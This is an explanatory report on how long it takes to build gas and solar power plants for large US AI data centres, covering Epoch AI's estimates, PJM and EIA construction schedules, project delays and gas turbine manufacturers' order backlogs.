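# Building gas and solar power plants for AI data centres: how long it takes and what slows it

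## What an AI campus needs, and the claim that power can be added in three to five years

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. A campus is one site with one or more of these buildings on a shared power supply. Most of the largest campuses are in the United States, and the biggest needs about as much electricity as San Diego. Developers can build a campus of that size in roughly two years, but arranging its power on the same schedule is harder. Grid connections are scarce, so many developers turn to new power plants of their own, mostly gas-fired, and some plan for solar.

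Time to power is the time from the decision to build until electricity reaches the computers. In August 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, suggested that gas or solar plants could supply a rapid expansion within three to five years of a decision. A developer who can get power in two or three years can order it at about the same time as the buildings, but one who needs five years has to commit before knowing which generation of chips the site will hold.

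### Capacity, energy and firm power

Power is the rate at which a plant delivers energy. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), and a plant running at 1 GW for an hour delivers one gigawatt-hour of energy. A plant's capacity is its maximum output, and its capacity factor is its average output divided by that maximum.

An AI campus with a capacity of 1 GW consumes about 6,100 gigawatt-hours a year if it uses 70% of that capacity on average. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically average 60–80%. A 1 GW gas plant can produce that much energy, but a 1 GW solar farm produces about 2,200 gigawatt-hours a year because its average output is about a quarter of its maximum. Three such farms would produce slightly more energy than the campus uses in a year, but none at night. The campus needs firm power, which is available at any hour, whatever the weather. Batteries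 can carry solar output into the evening, but Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, points out that they run down after a few hours.

A campus's power can also be counted as IT power, which covers only the computing hardware, or as facility power, which covers the whole site, including cooling and losses. Epoch AI usually converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for everyone else. A power plant has to supply the facility power. Companies and utilities often quote facility power for the finished site, so their figures can be much higher than an estimate of the IT power running today.

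### Plants and supply arrangements

The simplest gas plant is the simple-cycle plant, in which a gas turbine drives a generator and the exhaust heat is wasted. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas but has more equipment to install. Developers in a hurry also buy aeroderivative turbines (small turbines based on jet engines, sometimes mounted on trailers) or reciprocating engines (piston engines that burn gas, usually installed in long rows).

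A campus can draw on the public grid, on its own plants, or on both. To get grid power, the developer joins an interconnection queue, the list of plants or large customers waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. On-site power is generated on the customer's side of the utility meter, and a campus with no grid connection is off-grid. Many on-site plants are meant only as bridging power, which serves the campus until a grid connection or a permanent plant is ready. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a plan to use both on-site and grid power at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, starting with on-site gas and then connecting to the grid as demand grows. Some developers may also accept curtailment, a temporary cut in consumption when the grid is strained, to get a connection they otherwise wouldn't.

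Nearly every campus also has diesel generators, but only for emergencies. In the United States, sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements under the Clean Air Act, and gigawatt-scale diesel generation could pass that threshold within hours.

A solar project announced alongside a data centre does not always power it. Microsoft plans a 250 MW solar project in connection with its data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, but the electricity will go elsewhere and will match, on paper, some of the gas-fired power that the campus uses.

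### How big the campuses are and how fast they go up

The campus that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. At Amazon's usual ratio of total power to IT power, the whole New Carlisle facility needs roughly 1.2 GW. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, and New Carlisle 1,925 MW. Three other campuses are planned at between 1,500 and 1,750 MW.

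The record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, when it was 237 MW at a Google campus in Nebraska. Epoch AI fitted that trend in September 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. The fit has only six points, and two of them are cases of New Carlisle breaking its own record. The campuses due in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts. This could mean growth is starting to slow, though Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence.

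These numbers are all estimates, not meter readings. Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimate their power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then divide the total by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power. Where they know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the power each chip's server draws, which is more reliable but less often possible. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. For Abilene, six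 separate sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so the ranking of the top two sites could easily be wrong. The method is harder to apply at New Carlisle, where Amazon's buildings have no external cooling equipment to count, so the estimate there relies on regulatory filings, chip data and third-party reports.

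Epoch AI estimates build times from the same material, measuring from visible land clearing or construction until the site first reaches 1 GW of facility power. By default, it assumes that a building first operates 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if there is still no cooling or power equipment. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that gigawatt build times "can be 2 years or less". The dates for reaching 1 GW were still projections when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 large US data centres in November 2025, because Epoch AI did not expect the first gigawatt-scale site until the following year. Colossus 2 had the fastest projected build, at 12 months, according to Quartz (2026).

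The existing campus at New Carlisle provides a check. Construction began in September 2024, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the campus reached 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, about 18 months later, which implies a little under 1.1 GW for the whole facility. The trade press had already called the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when Epoch AI's estimate was 398 MW. Companies use that phrase loosely, so a build time is of little use without the amount of power available by then.

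One gigawatt of facility power two years after construction starts is therefore a fair benchmark for a fast American campus. However, Epoch AI expects its operational dates to be right to within six months only 80% of the time, which is a wide margin on a two-year build. A more serious problem is that the two years are counted from land clearing, when the developer may already have spent a year or more securing land, permits and a power supply. Epoch AI also leaves out planned campuses until construction has started and completion looks likely, so its data would not include a project that never found power. The two-year figure describes how fast developers build once they have a plausible source of electricity, and a comparison with a power plant's schedule has to count both from the same decision.

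### How much power a 2030 training run would need

Epoch AI made its claim about new power plants in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether developers could keep increasing the computation used to train the largest AI models about fourfold every year. It considered power, chip production, training data and delays in moving data between chips, and concluded that power would probably run short first.

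The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model of 2024, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip has a rating of 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling bring that to about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 MW. On trend, a leading training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. Three things hold down the power this requires:

- more efficient chips, for a factor of 4
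- a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, for a factor of 2
- longer training runs, which spread the work over more time, for a factor of 3

Together they give a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is between 5 and 6 GW, which Epoch AI gave as 6 GW. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if training runs did not get longer, the same calculation would give about 17 GW.

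A year later, Epoch AI redid the forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power sector. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) projects that the largest training runs will draw 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

| | 2024 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 27 MW (Llama 3.1 405B) | about 100 MW in early 2025 |
| Growth in computation | 4.1 times a year | 3.6 to 4.9 times a year |
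| Gain in hardware efficiency | about 41% a year, including the switch to 8-bit | 33–52% a year |
| Growth in length of training runs | 20% a year | 10–20% a year |
| Power of the largest run in 2030 | 6 GW | 4–16 GW |

The growth rates changed less than the final figures suggest. The 2024 calculation implies that power demand grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which is within the 2025 range of 2.2 to 2.9. The starting point changed more, because by early 2025 xAI had trained its Grok 3 model on at least 100,000 H100s in a data centre with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. The 2025 forecast also assumes that competition will stop developers from lengthening their training runs as quickly as before, and shorter runs need more power at once.

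Both are forecasts of what developers would want. The 2025 model contains no limit on supply, and Epoch AI warns in its summary that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030, especially towards the top of the range. A 10 GW training run also does not require a 10 GW campus. Google has already trained models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and a developer short of power at one site could do the same. But training is only part of the demand. EPRI estimated total US capacity for AI at 5 GW in 2025 and thought it could exceed 50 GW by 2030, so many campuses would need power at the same time.

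### The case for three to five years

Epoch AI stated in 2024 that gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, while nuclear plants average six to eight years worldwide and large hydroelectric dams have taken about ten. A footnote adds that full development, with planning and permits, takes longer. The solar figure includes planning but not permits.

Existing plants could not meet this demand. Epoch AI counted at least 27 US plants above 2.5 GW, but long-term contracts probably commit much of their output. Two utilities challenged Amazon's attempt to take 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, arguing that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs. Epoch AI also found only two US plants above 3 GW built since 2000. One of them, the West County Energy Center in Florida, received its construction permit in March 2006, and its third unit was completed in July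 2011.

These cases probably explain the range. Under two years of construction plus time for planning and permits comes to about three years, and the Florida plant took a little over five. The upper end depends heavily on that one project, which a utility built in stages with no AI customer waiting. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* later repeated the five-year figure for plants above 3 GW, though it expected strong government backing to change that. It also noted that 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 had not yet been planned in 2021. This is consistent with a lead time of up to six years, but the capacity was only planned and could be delayed.

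The total volume has better precedent. Between 2000 and 2010 the United States added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity, an average of 25 GW a year. The country has therefore built gas plants at the necessary rate before, and could do so again if drilling and pipelines keep up. The chief executive of NextEra, a large US utility, doubted that they would and thought renewable energy was more practical for data centres.

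Epoch AI weighed all this against three delays in the grid. Transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete. New plants had recently spent an average of five years in US interconnection queues. Transformers, which change the voltage so that power can be transmitted and used, could take up to two years to arrive.

Of the three delays, the queue weakens the estimate most. A new plant that waits five years for a connection has used up the whole range before it supplies any power, even if construction continues during the wait. Epoch AI was unsure how much the queue really limits new supply, since it held 1,480 GW of projects and most applicants eventually withdraw. Still, three to five years looks realistic mainly for a developer who already has a place in the queue or who builds on site without waiting for the grid. An on-site gas plant does not need a new long-distance transmission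 line, but it does need transformers, a gas pipeline, an air permit and turbines. Epoch AI's list of delays did not include turbine delivery times.

### Why money was not the obstacle

Epoch AI also found it fairly clear that developers could afford the plants. A gas plant would cost about $900 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $2,500 with carbon capture, which traps most of the carbon dioxide before it leaves the chimney. An H100 chip with its share of servers and cooling draws 1.7 kilowatts, so the generating capacity for each chip would cost between $1,500 and $4,000. A 270-day training run uses about 11,000 kilowatt-hours per chip. At 17 cents each, a deliberately high price set at twice the operating cost of a plant with carbon capture, the electricity would cost nearly $2,000. The chip cost about $30,000, so power would add at most ($4,000 + $2,000) / $30,000, or 20%, to the cost of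 the hardware.

By 2030 the share would rise from 20% to 40%, because computation per dollar doubles every two years while computation per watt doubles only every three. Over six years, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 8 and computation per watt by a factor of 4, so each dollar of chips would need twice as much power.

The 20% figure for gas includes carbon capture. Without it, and with the same doubling of operating costs, the figure is closer to 8%. Epoch AI estimated that solar with batteries costs more than $8,000 per kilowatt after accounting for solar's low average output. That is about $13,600 per chip, or 45% of the chip's price, though running costs afterwards are very low. A developer in a hurry has reason to prefer gas, because they value money now well above savings later.

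Based on these sums, developers can pay for power plants at roughly current prices, but it does not follow that paying more would bring the power sooner. A developer can outbid others for a turbine or a construction crew, but utility regulators limit how far anyone can outbid existing customers for electricity, and a higher bid may not shorten a grid study.

Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion. It could not tell how far spending could speed up grid expansion, and it expected political resistance to new plants, lines and pipelines, and conflict with technology companies' climate pledges. It therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. At about 15% growth a year, US data centre capacity would rise from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other computing would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might devote about 8 GW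 of that to a single training run spread over several sites. Epoch AI put the limit for a single campus at 1 to 5 GW.

Eight gigawatts is more than the six the 2030 training run needed, so the main result did not depend on rapid construction of new plants. The three-to-five-year estimate described what a determined buyer might add beyond that, and Epoch AI did not include it in its model. Its researchers have since grown more confident about supply, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 article in which they argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

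## Engineering schedules and completed plants: how long construction takes

Epoch AI's figure of less than two years for a gas or solar plant is a construction time, which runs from the first work on site until the plant can operate at full output. Development time is longer because it also includes finding land, designing the plant, getting permits and waiting for equipment. Published schedules start at different points, so two engineers can give 24 months and 44 months for much the same plant even if they agree on how long construction takes.

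Some of the most useful American schedules come from studies for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. PJM pays power companies to keep capacity available, and every few years its consultants estimate what a new plant would cost and when the builder would have to spend the money. The Brattle Group's *PJM CONE* (cost of new entry) *2026/2027 Report* (2022) includes a schedule for a combined-cycle plant. *Brattle 2025 CONE Report for PJM* (Newell, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) also covers simple-cycle plants and batteries. The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy prepared the schedules for both studies, drawing on its work on real projects.

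### The steps in building a gas plant

The developer first needs site control, which means owning the land or holding an option to buy it. A gas plant needs little land. Newell and colleagues allow 10 acres for a 390 MW simple-cycle plant and 60 acres for a 1,282 MW combined-cycle plant. Location matters more, because the site must be near a large gas pipeline and, unless the plant is off-grid, a high-voltage line. Newell and colleagues assume five miles of new pipe for either plant. Epoch AI cites the chief executive of NextEra as saying that sites exist for 1 GW data centres, but that one for a 5 GW data centre would be hard to find.

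Engineers can begin the design with typical dimensions, but they cannot finish designing the foundations until the developer has chosen a turbine, because each model has its own weight, anchor bolts and pipe connections. In the 2025 schedule, the developer fixes the price of the main gas equipment in month 5.

From then on, much of the work can overlap. While the manufacturer builds the turbine, crews on site clear and level the ground, drive piles, pour the foundations and lay underground pipes and cables. Other crews build the gas pipeline and the grid connection off site. When the turbine arrives, riggers set it and its generator on the foundations and align the shafts. Electricians and pipefitters then connect the fuel supply, exhaust, controls and transformer.

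Testing can't start until nearly everything else is ready. The turbine needs gas to burn and somewhere to send its electricity. The Brattle Group assumed in 2022 that builders would install the gas connection eight months before a combined-cycle plant was complete and the electrical connection seven months before. If either is late, a plant that looks finished may stand idle. An off-grid plant doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, but it still needs the campus, or a bank of large resistors, to absorb its output during tests.

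The tests use a lot of fuel. Newell and colleagues estimate that a simple-cycle plant generates about 200 gigawatt-hours during start-up and testing, as much as it would produce in three weeks at full output. They estimate more than 1,100 gigawatt-hours for the combined-cycle plant, or about five weeks at full output. The tests take longer than three or five weeks because engineers run the machines at part load and stop them between tests. A campus could use some of this electricity, but would need another source whenever the engineers shut the plant down.

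A combined-cycle plant also needs a boiler, a steam turbine, a condenser and a lot of pipework to connect them. Crews can build some of this while they install the gas turbine. They then have to weld the steam pipes, pressure-test them and blow them clean before steam enters the turbine, so the steam side usually finishes last. Some designs let the owner run the gas turbines first and add the steam equipment later. Building in stages is harder with the layout in the PJM study, where each gas turbine shares a shaft with its steam turbine.

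The longest sequence of dependent tasks sets the finish date. This is usually the site work, from foundations to installation to testing, if turbines are easy to buy, but when they are scarce it is turbine manufacturing, and extra workers on site cannot make up the time. Developers have responded by ordering earlier. According to Power Magazine's *Full Throttle*, owners used to leave boilers, transformers and switchgear to their construction contractors, but many now buy this equipment themselves, sometimes before they have permits. That lets manufacturing overlap with permitting, though the owner may be left with equipment for a plant that is refused a permit.

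### Engines, solar panels and batteries

Building a bank of reciprocating engines involves the same kinds of work in smaller pieces. Crews pour a slab or put up a long engine hall, place the engines in rows and connect them to shared fuel pipes, radiators and switchgear. *Natural Gas Generators*, a textbook chapter, lists modularity and quick starting among the advantages of gas engines. Modularity helps with the schedule because once the gas supply, the switchgear and the first few engines are ready, those engines can run while crews install the rest.

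The drawback is that a large plant needs many engines. Power plant engines range from roughly 2.5 MW to nearly 20 MW each, so 1 GW takes about 50 to 400 of them, plus spares for maintenance. The first engine may produce power early, but the plant can't reach the full gigawatt until the last ones are delivered.

Building a solar farm is even more repetitive. After surveying the soil, crews drive thousands of steel posts, mount the tracking frames that turn the panels towards the sun, attach the panels and run cables to inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. Batteries arrive in containers that sit on simple foundations. Different crews can do all these jobs at once in different parts of the site, so a developer who hires more crews can finish sooner. But all the panels feed the same substation, which needs a large transformer and, if the farm sells to the grid, a working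 grid connection. The finish date often depends on when these are ready.

Matching the annual consumption of a 1 GW campus takes about 2.8 GW of solar, which covers at least 14,000 acres at five or more acres per megawatt. A solar developer can therefore need leases with dozens of landowners to get site control, while a gas developer might deal with one.

### What the published schedules assume

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, publishes a lead time for each type of plant in its *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). This lead time covers a whole plant, whereas elsewhere the term means the wait for a piece of equipment. The EIA's figures are much shorter than PJM's.

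| Plant | EIA | Newell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle gas | 2 years | 44 months |
| Combined-cycle gas | 3 years | 50 months |
| Solar | 2 years | no schedule |
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | no schedule |
| Batteries alone | 1 year | 20 months |

The EIA and PJM plants are fairly similar in size. EIA's simple-cycle plant with a large industrial turbine is 419 MW, compared with 390 MW in the PJM study, and the larger of its two combined-cycle plants is 1,227 MW, compared with 1,282 MW. EIA also gives two years for a 211 MW aeroderivative plant. It has no entry for gas-fired reciprocating engines, which many data centre developers are buying.

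EIA used the PJM study to raise its construction cost estimates by about 40% for simple-cycle plants and 20% for combined-cycle plants, but its lead times are still 20 and 14 months shorter than the study's. The most likely reason is that the figures have different uses. EIA's lead times go into a national model that plans in whole years, and they seem to change little with the market. An older EIA table, from when 2023 was the earliest opening date for a new battery, gives the same lead times of two years for solar and one year for batteries. The PJM schedules have to show when a particular builder would spend money, so the consultants have more reason to keep them current. The PJM figures are the better guide for a developer planning a gas plant now.

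Between the two PJM studies, the combined-cycle schedule grew from 32 months in 2022 to 50 months in 2025. Both plants consist of two identical units, each with one gas turbine and one steam turbine, and the newer plant is only about a tenth larger. That difference seems unlikely to add 18 months of work on site. Newell and colleagues point to scarce equipment, permits and grid connection procedures, so most of the added time was probably spent waiting.

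If so, construction itself may not have slowed much. In the 2022 schedule, 82% of the spending fell in the last 18 months, when crews would have been doing most of the heavy work. That is consistent with Epoch AI's "less than two years" if that figure covers only construction. But the Brattle Group assumed that the developer would buy the land six to twelve months before construction began. Adding that to the 32 months gives 38 to 44 months from land purchase to full operation, and this was before turbines became scarce.

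Under the 2025 schedules, a new gas plant had almost no chance of opening by June 2028. To open by then, a combined-cycle project would have had to start by April 2024 and a simple-cycle project by October 2024, both before Newell and colleagues published in April 2025. A battery project could have started as late as October 2026. Newell and colleagues concluded that neither type of gas plant could go from PJM's early-2026 auction to operation in time for the delivery years starting in June 2028 or June 2029. PJM (2026) was still relying on their review that January, when it asked federal regulators to approve its new auction rules.

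Estimates for solar differ even more widely, and they come from groups with a stake in the answer. IEEFA, an institute that argues against new gas plants, gives 18 to 36 months for wind and solar projects in *The Misguided Stampede to Build Gas Power Plants* (2026) and says the hardware is readily available. NCEA, a think tank that expects gas to supply most of the new demand, puts large-scale solar and wind in the five-to-ten-year category in *The Rise of AI*. Much of the gap comes from transmission, because IEEFA counts the time to build the project, while NCEA includes the new lines needed to carry power from distant solar and wind farms. A developer with enough land beside the campus could come much closer to the IEEFA figure, but the 14,000 acres needed rule that out in many places.

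### Planned dates and what happened to them

Gas projects in PJM have often missed their schedules. Newell and colleagues list 12 gas projects with target dates before June 2028, of which ten are new plants and two are coal plants converting to gas. By October 2024, when the consultants took the data from PJM's queue, six had passed their target dates and had not opened. Those six were already between about 4 and 43 months late, with a median of a little over two years.

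The six late projects probably make the delays look worse than they are. Five were smaller than 60 MW, and some may have been dormant. The sixth was a 569 MW simple-cycle project at Chesterfield, Virginia, with a target date of June 2023. Another 569 MW at the same site had a target date of December 2029, so the earlier date was probably no longer a serious plan. A list of unfinished projects also leaves out plants that opened on time, so although it shows that queue dates are poor forecasts, it can't be used to estimate the typical delay for completed plants.

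The target dates for the larger projects on the list had not yet passed, but two of the projects had little time left. Two 575 MW combined-cycle units in Sullivan, Indiana, were due to open in June 2025. Eight months before that, PJM's records still listed both at the "engineering and procurement" stage. Unless the records were well behind the work on site, neither unit could have opened on time.

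Delays are common beyond PJM too. Power Magazine reported in early 2026 that 52 GW of approved generation was waiting for construction in the region of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. Projects with 32 GW of that capacity, or about 60%, had reported delays to their opening dates. The figure covers every type of plant and does not measure how long the delays were. Some of these projects may also have lacked a customer or a loan, which are not construction problems.

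Among completed plants, Florida's West County Energy Center is the best match for a multi-gigawatt campus, and it took five years to build. It is only one example, but it suggests that the schedule for a single 1.2 GW plant may be too short for a site three times as large.

Smaller plants have shorter planned schedules. The PJM Power Providers Group (2026), which represents power plant owners, lists a 216 MW gas plant in New Albany, Ohio, with construction starting in the last quarter of 2025 and service in 2027. That allows 12 to 27 months for construction, a range that includes EIA's two years. The 2027 service date has only been announced, and the plant's capacity is less than a fifth of the New Carlisle campus's load.

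Recent US data suggest that supplies can affect solar schedules more than work on site. Berkeley Lab's *Utility-Scale Solar, 2023 Edition* (2023) tracks US solar projects larger than 5 MW. Additions fell in 2022, partly because of temporary tariffs and customs inspections under a law against forced labour. In 2023, installations were running 50% ahead of the same point in 2022. This quick recovery suggests that many sites and crews had been ready and waiting for panels. A developer who already has panels should therefore have a more predictable schedule than these national figures imply.

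### Why a fast country does not mean a fast site

The strongest historical evidence for rapid construction is the US gas boom, which added a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010. The total built was larger, because the net figure subtracts plants that closed. The current boom is smaller so far. E&E News' *Trump and AI spark a natural gas boom* reports that at the start of 2025 EIA expected 23 GW of new gas plants between 2026 and 2030, and that it has since raised its forecast to 66 GW. That averages about 13 GW a year, roughly half the net pace of the earlier decade.

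A national rate does not reveal how long each plant took. If a country completes plants at a steady rate, then

capacity under construction = capacity completed per year × years to build each plant.

Measuring construction time requires the start and finish dates of individual projects, because annual completions can be the same whether plants take three years or five to build. A country completing 25 GW a year could have 75 GW under construction at three years per plant, or 125 GW at five.

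Most of the projects behind these totals are small. The California Public Utilities Commission (2025) counted 12,326 MW of batteries in operation by early May 2025, spread across 187 projects that averaged 66 MW each. A developer who wanted 1 GW of batteries at one campus would need the equivalent of fifteen of these projects on one site, connected through one substation.

The extreme case is China, whose National Energy Administration counted about 277 GW of new solar capacity in 2024. That is more than the net gain from the ten-year American gas boom, though solar panels produce much less energy per gigawatt. More than 40% of the new capacity was distributed solar, much of it on rooftops, where thousands of crews can work at once without sharing a substation or an access road. China's total is good evidence that factories can make panels in enormous quantities and that installers can keep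 up, but it is weak evidence about how soon 3 GW could be running at a single American campus, where the developer also has to assemble the land and build one very large electrical connection.

Units on a single site share a gas pipeline, a switchyard and the local supply of welders and electricians, which can stagger their completion. If the first unit takes *T* months and each later unit follows *d* months after the one before, then *n* units take *T* + (*n* − 1)*d* months. Four combined-cycle plants of the PJM type would supply about 5 GW. If the first took 50 months, all four would be ready in 50 months with no gap between them, 68 months with six-month gaps, or 86 months with one-year gaps.

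The national record suggests that the country could find enough workers for the fastest case. But those workers and the turbines for all four plants would have to be available in one county at the same time. According to NCEA, many planned data centres need more than 1 GW and are expected to be finished in two or three years, a combination of size and speed with no precedent in the history of electric utilities.

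Companies with unusually good access to equipment still plan to build in stages. The power company NRG has partnered with the turbine maker GE Vernova and the construction firm Kiewit to build four gas projects totalling about 5.4 GW. Utility Dive (2025) reported in November 2025 that they planned to open 1.2 GW by 2029, another 1.2 GW by 2030, and 3 GW between 2030 and 2032. That is three to four years for the first 1.2 GW and up to seven for all 5.4 GW. The projects serve two separate grid regions, so crowding on one site cannot explain all the gaps between stages. The gaps may reflect turbine deliveries or the timing of customers.

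A campus does not need all its power on the first day, because its buildings open in stages. A developer can therefore accept a slow finish if the first generating units arrive early and the rest keep pace with the computers, which favours equipment that can be added in small units. IFP, a think tank, argued in 2024 that on-site gas turbines could readily supply hundreds of megawatts, and it expected AI companies to want 5 GW clusters within five years. Hundreds of megawatts would be enough to open the first buildings of such a campus, but reaching 5 GW would take thirteen simple-cycle plants of 390 MW each.

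## Manufacturers' order books: turbines, engines, transformers and solar equipment

In the second quarter of 2026 GE Vernova, the biggest turbine maker, shipped 13 large gas turbines and 16 aeroderivatives (GE Vernova, 2026). Their combined capacity was about 3 GW, less than one 5 GW campus needs. The company took orders for 52 large turbines and 61 aeroderivatives that quarter. Its main rivals, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan, also have years of orders to fill.

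### How a turbine order works

A buyer usually starts with a slot reservation, a paid option on a future place in the manufacturer's production schedule. The down payment is generally non-refundable, and the reservation gives the buyer time to arrange land, permits, gas and a builder. When the project is ready, the buyer converts the reservation into a firm order for a particular machine and makes further payments as the factory builds it.

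GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors in July 2026 that the company does not book an order until the customer has a firm path to the schedule, including a pipeline and a construction contractor. A reservation is therefore weaker evidence that a plant will be built than an order is.

Strazik said that a large turbine could take another 18 months at the site after it leaves the factory in Greenville, South Carolina. Turbines that ship in 2030 and 2031 would start running in 2032 and 2033.

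### How much the makers have sold

GE Vernova's published total of firm orders and reservations was 62 GW in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and has since almost doubled.

| End of | GE Vernova's gas turbines under contract |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | about 80 GW |
| March 2026 | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 116 GW |
| September 2026 | 122 GW |
| December 2026 (company forecast) | at least 130 GW |

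The last two figures come from the October results, in which GE Vernova (2026) raised its year-end forecast from 125 GW. In June the total consisted of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations. The company expected firm orders to exceed reservations by December as reservations became orders.

The order book grew by 6 GW in the third quarter, down from 16 GW in the second. Faster deliveries explain some of the slowdown. If the factories shipped the 5 GW they had planned, customers signed for about 11 GW, compared with 20 GW in the second quarter. Demand may be cooling, or buyers may be reluctant to pay a deposit on a turbine that arrives in 2031.

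About 80% of the contracted capacity in July was for traditional customers such as utilities, and 20% was for data centres. Data centres' true share is probably higher, because some of those utilities are buying turbines to serve them.

Reports in mid-2026 put Siemens Energy's order book at nearly 70 GW and Mitsubishi's at 35 GW. The totals are only roughly comparable because not all manufacturers count reservations the same way. Siemens Energy published its annual results on 11 November, and Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) describes a record year in which the company's profit margin more than doubled to 12.4%. The company also set ambitious growth targets, which dpa-AFX's *Hoher Strombedarf* (2026) links to rising global electricity demand.

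All three makers are expanding. GE Vernova had been shipping about 3 GW a quarter and planned to raise that to 5 GW, or 20 GW a year, from July 2026. It aims for 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Siemens Energy planned in 2025 to reach more than 30 GW a year by about 2030, and Mitsubishi said that year that it would double its output within two years.

### Why output rises slowly

The hardest parts to make are in the hot section, just behind the combustion chamber, where the gas is hotter than the melting point of the blades. Foundries cast these blades from nickel alloys, many as single crystals, around ceramic cores that leave narrow passages for cooling air. Only a few foundries can do this well, and they also supply jet engine makers. GE Vernova therefore has to arrange castings and large forgings long before it needs them. The extra parts for its 2028 increase are due to arrive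 in 2027.

The factories also need machine tools and people who can use them. GE Vernova expected to have installed about 400 new machines by the end of 2026. Its finance chief, Ken Parks, said it began hiring for the latest increase about a year ahead so that new workers could train beside experienced ones. In December 2025, the company described a new labour contract that lets it schedule normal shifts at weekends (GE Vernova, 2025).

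Another reason makers have been cautious is that they remember the last bust. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could build about 400 large turbines a year but that customers wanted about 110. Siemens and General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, each cut thousands of jobs. A factory that opens in 2030 has to make money long after the current rush.

A lack of money is not limiting the manufacturers' expansion. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova spent a combined $1.4 billion on research and capital equipment and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In November, Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion of additional share buybacks. GE Vernova is expanding within its existing factories and covering the cost with customers' down payments.

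Still, the plans have grown quickly. In October 2025 Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova saw no reason to expand beyond 20 GW a year. By December it was working towards 24 GW, and by July 2026 towards 30 GW. In December 2025 it also expected its total backlog, including maintenance contracts, to reach $200 billion by 2028. In April, GE Vernova (2026) brought that date forward to 2027, and in October to the end of 2026. Today's expansion plans could be revised again, so they may not be a ceiling for 2031.

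However, Strazik expects spare parts for overhauls to take up some of the factories' new capacity by the middle of the 2030s. GE Vernova had 130 of its largest and most efficient turbines running in July, and 325 either running or under contract. Each needs a major overhaul about every four years.

### How long a new buyer waits

The simplest estimate divides the backlog by annual deliveries:

wait = capacity already under contract ÷ capacity delivered per year.

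For GE Vernova at the end of September 2026, this gives a wait of 6.1 years (122 GW ÷ 20 GW a year). But output should rise during the wait. If the company delivered 5 GW in the last quarter of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in each of 2028 and 2029, and 30 GW a year from 2030, it would have delivered 103 GW by the end of 2030. It would clear the remaining 19 GW by August 2031, reducing the wait to 4.9 years.

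Some of the 122 GW may never be delivered. A developer may reserve turbines from two makers for one plant and later drop one reservation. A utility and a developer may each reserve turbines for the same campus. Projects also fail for lack of a permit or a tenant. The table shows how much these possibilities could affect the total, assuming that firm orders make up half of it.

| Assumption | Capacity ahead of the buyer | Wait for delivery |
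|---|---|---|
| Everything is real, output stays at 20 GW a year | 122 GW | 6.1 years |
| Everything is real, each increase comes a year late | 122 GW | 5.2 years |
| Everything is real, output rises as planned | 122 GW | 4.9 years |
| A fifth of reservations lapse | 110 GW | 4.5 years |
| Every data centre contract disappears | 98 GW | 4.1 years |
| Every reservation lapses | 61 GW | 2.8 years |

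The last case is unrealistic, since customers have paid for these places and were converting them to orders in 2026. A wait of four to five years is more likely. If AI spending collapsed and only the data centre contracts disappeared, the wait would shorten by less than a year, although utilities would probably cancel some of their own plans too.

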